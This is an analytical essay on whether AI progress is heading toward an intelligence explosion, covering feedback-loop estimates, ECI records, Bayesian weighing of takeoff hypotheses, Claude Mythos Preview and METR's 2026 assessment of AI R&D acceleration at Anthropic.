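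The chip figures are compatible with a high r, though they are often used as evidence that an intelligence explosion would fizzle. Over 40 years, growth of 35% a year amounts to about 17 doublings, while a 20-fold increase in researchers amounts to a little over four. Chips therefore doubled about four times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson's estimates of r for computer hardware are even higher, at roughly 5 to 7, though he thinks they may be too high because factories also improved through practice. Progress in chips did not explode because better chips did not automatically supply more chip researchers, the way better software would supply more AI researchers in the AI loop.

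*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between work and time. Each further improvement can take more work and still come sooner than the last one did, provided the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required. For example, printing and digital networks let people share results and work in parallel, so they repeated less of each other's work.

Ten researchers working in parallel rarely achieve in one month what one achieves in ten, and Eth and Davidson leave this out of their basic projection. They say that including it would bring every curve closer to steady exponential growth, though they expect AIs to coordinate better than people because AIs can share databases and copy themselves. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solved many problems faster but added little to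 AI's ability to solve harder ones. He grants that the data are thin and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result. If he is right, millions of copies of a human-level AI would do routine research very quickly and then get stuck on the same hard problems that stop one copy.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether AI was already improving itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or chips. They multiplied three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

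The first is the return to research, which is essentially r. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates suggest that efficiency and effort were each roughly tripling every year, so they use a value of 1. Their measure of effort includes computing power as well as people, unlike Epoch's count of published authors.

The second is how much a model's capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Using the relationship between training compute and the ECI, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

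The third quantity is how much more research a company can do when its AI gains one ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence about this, so they calculate how large the effect would need to be. If the first quantity is 1, research effort has to double whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, so each of the 4.5 points must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting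 stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the threshold. Naam's September essay puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. Two other features of the calculation could make the shortfall look too large. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the return. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return over those points would be about 17%, just above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list one 2026 estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would raise the first quantity to about 2.1 and lower the threshold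 to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated.

The result is therefore much less secure than the single comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. It also covers a period when people still did much of the work, so it cannot rule out an explosion once AI does nearly all of it. METR's November 2026 measurement of faster progress at Anthropic has since added to the case that the feedback loop is strengthening.

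The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied research spending and found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The rising cost alone is weak evidence about the loop, because each doubling of software takes more work than the last at any finite value of r. Their model is more relevant because it addresses whether the difficulty rises faster than AI's ability to overcome it.

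Forecasters were also doubtful before the latest models appeared. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided. These forecasts can all be right, because AI could take over all AI research while each improvement still took longer than the last.

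### The argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, expects a much stronger loop because of what happened in mathematics. He writes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in any field where a computer can check the answers and let the AI practise thousands of times.

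Patel thinks AI research is such a field. Much of it is persistently trying many ideas and connecting results from neighbouring areas, which AI already does well in mathematics. He estimates that AI works about ten times as fast as a human and, because it never stops, could do roughly 50 times as much work each week. Automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times as many training environments for AI to practise in. If he is right, data from before the change would badly understate r's effect, because the loop would go from weak to very strong within a year or two.

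Mathematics does show that slow progress on easy problems is a poor guide to how soon AI will solve hard ones. Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman at the most formal parts of mathematics and coding. But checking a proof takes little compute once it is in a form a computer can read, while checking whether a new training method works at full scale may take an expensive training run. Fifty times as much thinking would not produce 50 times as many of those runs. The 15-minute horizon in OpenAI's research data suggests that AI research had not yet advanced the way mathematics had by mid-2026.

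Even a sudden leap in AI research might not carry over to other work. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* compares AI trained mainly on mathematics and coding with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. The country would not get rich, because mathematical skill helps too little in other jobs. The essay suggests that AI, too, will probably have to learn most kinds of work separately. It adds that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive.

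Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The narrow abilities can accelerate alone while a lack of data holds back the broad ones. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a narrow system might discover a more efficient way of learning and so speed up everything else. Patel himself has suspected that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. In that case, an intelligence explosion in software could take months, but AI would need years to learn the rest of the world's work, and superintelligence in the sense used here would arrive only after those years.

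## What incremental model releases show about takeoff

Since 2023, AI companies have released many models, each only modestly better than the last. This is some evidence against the idea that AGI will come from one sudden insight. But it hardly distinguishes a slow takeoff from one that turns fast once AI can do AI research, because people who expect either also expected small steps at this stage.

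### The public record

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 2.5 points higher on the ECI than any earlier model and about 24 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023. Nine other models had held the record in between. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100.

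The table lists every record since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and the gains may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Released | ECI | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
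| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

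Some of these gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so it may not have been better. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, it would list fewer leaders, and several would have led for longer.

The record also contains one fairly clear jump. The gains from o1-mini and o1 came three months apart and make up about a third of all progress from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch's trend line for models without o1's kind of reasoning reaches about 134 in mid-December 2024 (90% interval: 129 to 139), but o1 scored 142.7. At the earlier pace of about 6 points a year, o1 was more than a year ahead of the trend.

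Progress did not return to the old pace afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. Whichever date is right, the small gains beforehand did not predict the speedup. Each of the four records between GPT-4 and o1-mini had added 1.2 points or less, and a forecast of continued slow progress based on them would have been wrong within months.

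METR's time horizons also rose in modest steps, with much more uncertainty. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's estimate of a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, about 25% longer than the previous best, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR called a "low-risk incremental improvement". But METR's interval for that model ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a range of more than two doublings, which is too wide to reveal a moderate change of pace.

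When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, more than twice the model's original lead over Grok 4. The enlarged set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Whether recent models leapt ahead can depend on the success rate used to measure their time horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, commenters noticed that growth seemed to speed up on the 50% chart while the 80% chart stayed close to its earlier line. One of them said some METR staff suspected that the recent 50% estimates were noisy.

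Equal proportional gains on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AIs. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range around 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons that year.

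METR's chart has carried a warning about its 16-hour limit since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially in the November revision by Kinniment and colleagues, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

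### Release dates determine the size of a step

The average gain per release is the yearly gain divided by the number of releases. If AI improves by 15 ECI points a year, a company that releases three models a year gains an average of 5 points per release, and one that releases ten gains 1.5, though the underlying progress is the same.

This arithmetic fits the public data quite well. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to 15 × 7/52 = 2.0 points, and the median gain of the 17 records since GPT-4 is also 2.0. Once we know how fast the index is rising and how often the lead changes, the small steps provide almost no further information about takeoff.

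Small steps can also add up to a large change that users never see all at once. By Epoch's formula, a gain of 2.5 points raises a score from 50% to 55% on a benchmark like WeirdML, or to 63% on one like ARC-AGI. A gain of 24 points raises it to 87% on the first and 99% on the second. If neither OpenAI nor anyone else had released a model between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen one large jump.

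Competition makes the steps even smaller. Google's best score rose by about seven points from the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro that November. But Gemini 3 Pro beat the industry record by only 2.8 points, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in the meantime. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reads the frequent changes of leader as a sign of fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps.

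Companies could therefore speed up progress without making larger gains per release. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year and a new model took the lead every three and a half weeks, each record would still gain two points. At 150 points a year, weekly releases would gain about three points each, roughly as much as GPT-5.5 Pro did. An intelligence explosion could look incremental to someone who compared each model only with the one before it. Companies can also keep their best models private for months, in which case the public record lags behind the best score achieved.

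### Three hypotheses

The record can still help choose between hypotheses if they predict different things about the period so far. Suppose there are only three possibilities. Progress might stay gradual through AGI and beyond, it might be gradual until AI automates AI research and then become fast, or one sudden insight might produce AGI from systems that were nowhere near it.

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each hypothesis:

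updated probability = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all three)

The prior is how probable a hypothesis seemed beforehand, and the likelihood is how probable an incremental record would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose all three hypotheses have a prior of one-third, and the likelihoods are 0.9 for gradual progress throughout, 0.8 for gradual progress followed by a fast takeoff, and 0.2 for a sudden insight. The equal priors cancel, so the probability of each hypothesis given the record is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 1.9. The results are 47% for gradual progress throughout, 42% for gradual progress followed by a fast takeoff, and 11% for a sudden insight.

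These likelihoods are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table shows how much depends on them.

| Priors | Likelihoods | Gradual throughout | Gradual, then fast | Sudden insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Equal | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Equal | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| Equal | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 35% | 62% | 3% |

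In the first row, the odds of gradual progress throughout against a late fast takeoff move only from 1:1 to 9:8. The combined probability of the two hypotheses with a fast phase falls from 67% to 53%, but only because the sudden insight drops from 33% to 11%. The late fast takeoff rises from 33% to 42%. In the last row, someone who began by thinking a late fast takeoff twice as likely as gradual progress throughout still considers it more likely at the end.

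A forecaster would need a reason to assign a likelihood of 0.5 to the late fast takeoff. They might have expected AI to automate research by 2026, or expected a few large releases instead of many small ones. Without such a prediction, it is hard to see why gradual progress before automation should count against a fast takeoff after it.

The 0.2 for a sudden insight may also be too low. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are about three and a quarter years apart. If an insight is equally likely to arrive each year, a 0.2 probability of none arriving in that time implies a chance of about 39% a year. If the chance were only 10% a year, the probability of no insight would be about 0.7, as in the fourth row, and the record would be fairly weak evidence even against a sudden insight.

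Incremental releases may also have barely improved some abilities. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from their mistakes by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they do. If AGI requires learning from experience and current models lack that ability, a breakthrough there could matter a great deal, even after years of steady gains on other tests.

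Counting every release separately would also be a mistake, because the releases are not independent tests. They share the same trend and the same competitive market, and both gradual hypotheses predict another modest upgrade for as long as people still do most AI research. Someone who ignored this and applied the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8 to each of the 17 records since GPT-4 would get odds of more than seven to one for gradual progress throughout.

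### AI 2027 also predicted gradual progress

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff that starts with small steps. *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario as follows. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

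Anyone who believed this scenario should therefore have expected modest upgrades in 2025 and 2026. The team also did not treat its dates as a central forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other members had later medians. The announcement described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile in speed.

In the discussion of tdo's post, one commenter nevertheless called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. To match it, a model released within five months would have needed a horizon nearly ten times as long. Another commenter noted that the best score on a test of software repairs was 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of that month.

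These were good objections to the curve. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that from June to October 2026 the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly than AI 2027 had projected. But even if the scenario is wrong about how soon AI will automate research, it could still be right about what happens afterwards. And after METR's November study of Anthropic, Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

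### Whether the old debate has had a test

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris began a forum exchange about whether recent years bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky confirmed there that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but he did not extend this concession to AI beyond Einstein's level.

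Another participant asked what evidence could have changed anybody's mind about takeoff. Christiano's test is based on world output, which AI had not yet visibly affected. The participant argued that takeoff in this sense had not started, so there had been little chance to observe whether it would be slow.

Someone else replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled. Existing systems are fairly general, exceed most people in some areas and already speed up programming and mathematics, yet they fall short of AGI. The response was that Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before powerful AI arrived, and it plainly has not done so yet. If takeoff has begun, or if AGI is only a few years away, Christiano would have to call this takeoff fast.

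I think that answer is right about Christiano's test. It means that people who expect both slow takeoff in his sense and very short timelines can't easily use the incremental record as an argument, because such timelines leave little time for a four-year doubling. The record is better evidence about the years before AGI, and Yudkowsky has admitted a mistake about those years. In a similar discussion, one commenter who expects sudden change called the smoothness so far "mildly surprising", but had always expected the sudden part to begin when AI became good enough to do AI research.

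### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and first gave it to partner organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in software. Many people thought it was a break from earlier incremental releases. How big a jump it was depends mainly on which earlier models we compare it with.

Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic also fitted trends with a bend at one of its earlier models. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The estimated acceleration varies from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold because so few models come after the bend.

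On the public scale, Todd cites an estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview and warns that it is probably slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for the week of the model's release was at 159.6, with a 90% interval of 156.7 to 164.2, so the estimate puts the model about five weeks ahead of trend. It would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro's record by roughly 2.5 points, the same margin by which GPT-5 beat the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 just over two weeks later.

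Todd suggested that the two indexes disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, but one of his readers pointed out that the estimate of 161 is a conversion of Anthropic's data. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had been behind, so Mythos Preview was a large step for the company but an ordinary one for the industry. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 155 on the public index, which puts Mythos Preview six points higher, or about five months of progress at the industry's pace.

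Todd offers four possible causes. The result might be a fluke, or a case of Anthropic catching up. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. The model's price was about five times its predecessor's, which suggests that the model was about five times larger. AI might have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, in which case progress on long tasks should continue to accelerate. Or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple their pace.

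He finds the first two most plausible. Anthropic staff reported large gains from using AI, but Todd cites an outside estimate that their productivity had risen only about 1.6-fold. Since research also needs chips, he calculates that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to fit six months of progress into two. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. As for general planning skills, a reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who can finish tasks lasting weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

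Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch's line and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it. Both scores are well inside the interval, though Epoch used both models to fit the line, which brings it closer to them. No later release in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August, when the trend stood at 165. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fell on the company's earlier trend. METR's time horizons could not settle the question, because Todd expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview and the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours.

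The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Part of the rise may have occurred because many organisations had begun searching with AI and there were many old flaws to find. Still, an index that averages dozens of benchmarks can rise smoothly while AI becomes far more useful in one field, and governments may care more about that field than about the average.

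Zvi agrees that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace of improvement, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

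### What would tell the hypotheses apart

The most useful observations are those on which the three hypotheses disagree before the outcome is obvious.

| Observation | Gradual throughout | Gradual, then fast | Sudden insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the ECI | Changes little, or slowly | Keeps steepening as AI takes over research | Steady until one abrupt break |
| Jumps above trend | Rare and small | Larger after automation, unless releases become more frequent | One jump worth years of progress |
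| Lead of one developer over the next | Stays at weeks or months | Widens if AI research feeds on itself | Widens at once |
| World output | Speeds up before AI can do all the work | May look ordinary until after automation | Looks ordinary until the insight |

A single speedup in AI progress is not enough to show an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to come sooner than the last. The speedup in 2024 came with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons had since been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven before. It forecast a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of computing power. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would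 have, even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research.

Detecting a new slope also takes time. The upper edge of Epoch's interval in April 2026 was about 4.6 points above the trend. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, models would need about four months to cross that edge, and longer if companies delayed their releases. People would notice the faster pace in time if the takeoff lasted years, but most of a six-month takeoff would be over before they did.

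The lead between developers is easier to track. At the end of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best released model, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. If one company's AI began improving itself much faster than its rivals' AI, this gap should grow. But a narrow gap between released models is only limited reassurance, because the leader could use its best system for research and sell a weaker one.

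The best economic evidence of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be output growth before full automation. AI companies' revenue responds sooner, but it can mislead. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's own growth does.

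Todd also watches the price of computing power. Chip rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote worker while chips were still scarce, he expects the rent to approach an office wage of about $50 an hour. Companies would pay that price as soon as the AI was worth it to them, perhaps years before the extra work appeared in world output.

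## The acceleration measured in 2026 and the dispute over it

Outsiders cannot tell from public releases how quickly an AI company is improving the models it keeps to itself. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can do much less real research on its own than the usual charts suggest.

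### What METR could see

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how much computing power it used in training and how efficiently it used that power. Zvi lists other material, including staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR's team often and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

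*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's main result therefore depends on scores that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a cut mattered, but it admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

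Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

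METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had more at stake because it planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence that its research was speeding up might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether the company would have leaned toward overstating the speedup or understating it.

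### A pace 1.9 times as fast

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

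The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. When a model solves ten more tasks than its predecessor, it has gained only a few points if those tasks are slightly harder than the ones already solved, but far more if they are much harder. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about 13 months at its earlier pace, and at the high end nearly three years.

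METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, based on the benchmark scores and other evidence, including the parts that Anthropic removed. Most, but not all, of the project's staff agreed. They said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, they had thought beforehand that a large acceleration was unlikely. Improvements get harder to find and depend on growing computing power, so they thought a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else.

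Even with a better statistical method, the estimate could be too high, because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest for AI to practise. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at broader, less clearly defined work.

Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its pace before October 2025 was 20% below normal, its pace afterwards was only about 1.5 times normal (1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52). There is some evidence for this: the record score on the public ECI, which covers the whole industry, rose at a fairly steady rate over the same period, so part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up with its rivals. But Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the public index in June 2026, and Anthropic's later unreleased models continued the faster trend, so catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

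METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months. In the past, the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. If AI was taking over more research tasks during the year, an average since October 2025 would understate the pace at the end of that period.

### Models the public had not seen

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already asked whether Claude Mythos Preview was a temporary boost or the start of lasting acceleration. One model could not settle this, because a one-time jump and a faster trend can produce the same score at first.

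Suppose an AI company gets a one-time boost worth six months of progress and otherwise continues at its old pace, while another company's pace doubles. The boost arrives within the first six months. The table shows how far each company has advanced, in months of progress at the old pace.

| Time since the change | One-time boost | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 15 months | 18 months |
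| 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

After six months, nobody could tell the two companies apart by their latest scores. After nine months, they are three months apart, which at Anthropic's earlier pace is about four points on its index. Errors in a few scores could still hide a gap that small. The gap doubles by the end of the year, so most of the evidence comes from the newest models.

Anthropic had not released its newest models. The Indian Express reports that METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR placed models on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful details in the assessment. A company can use a model to help build its successor long before releasing either one.

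Zvi thinks these unreleased models rule out a one-time jump at Mythos Preview. METR said only that the models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues studied AI's ability to do AI research, but they evaluated public models, so outsiders still have no independent measurement of the unreleased models the finding depends on.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

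METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Computing power was still growing and still contributed to progress.

METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The percentage refers only to the extra progress. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24.

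Causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. The start of the acceleration is therefore weaker evidence that AI is improving AI than the later months are.

Another researcher said people often used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to turn into an experiment, but with AI they try many more. METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them, although there were early signs of it working more independently in some parts of model training.

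In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress.

A simple calculation shows how both the polls and METR's estimate could be right. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on researchers' own work, and half on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast but leaves the waiting unchanged, the process takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so progress is about 1.85 times as fast. The earlier sixfold gain would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so doubling it to twelvefold would add less than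 10% to the pace. The equal split is invented, but whenever some of the work can't be sped up, large gains for individual researchers become much smaller gains for the company.

METR did not find evidence of any shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is only weak evidence against the waiting half of the example staying fixed, because METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion. A doubled pace also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was adding people and chips throughout. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

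### Anthropic's own estimates

METR's figure was close to the estimates Anthropic had already published in its August risk report and its system cards. System cards accompany new models and describe how they performed in tests.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's fitted trends after Mythos Preview | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the risk report | Just under 2 |
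| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's benchmark analysis | 1.9 |

In the risk report, Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR's 1.9 measures benchmark progress from all causes. The last three rows are also not evidence that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks. The first of them is a minimum, and METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from newer unreleased models.

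With months of additional models included, the estimate has moved close to the lower end of the range from Anthropic's fitted trends. So the pace has remained well above its earlier level, but the most dramatic interpretation of Mythos Preview was wrong.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the research speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration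 that was occurring".

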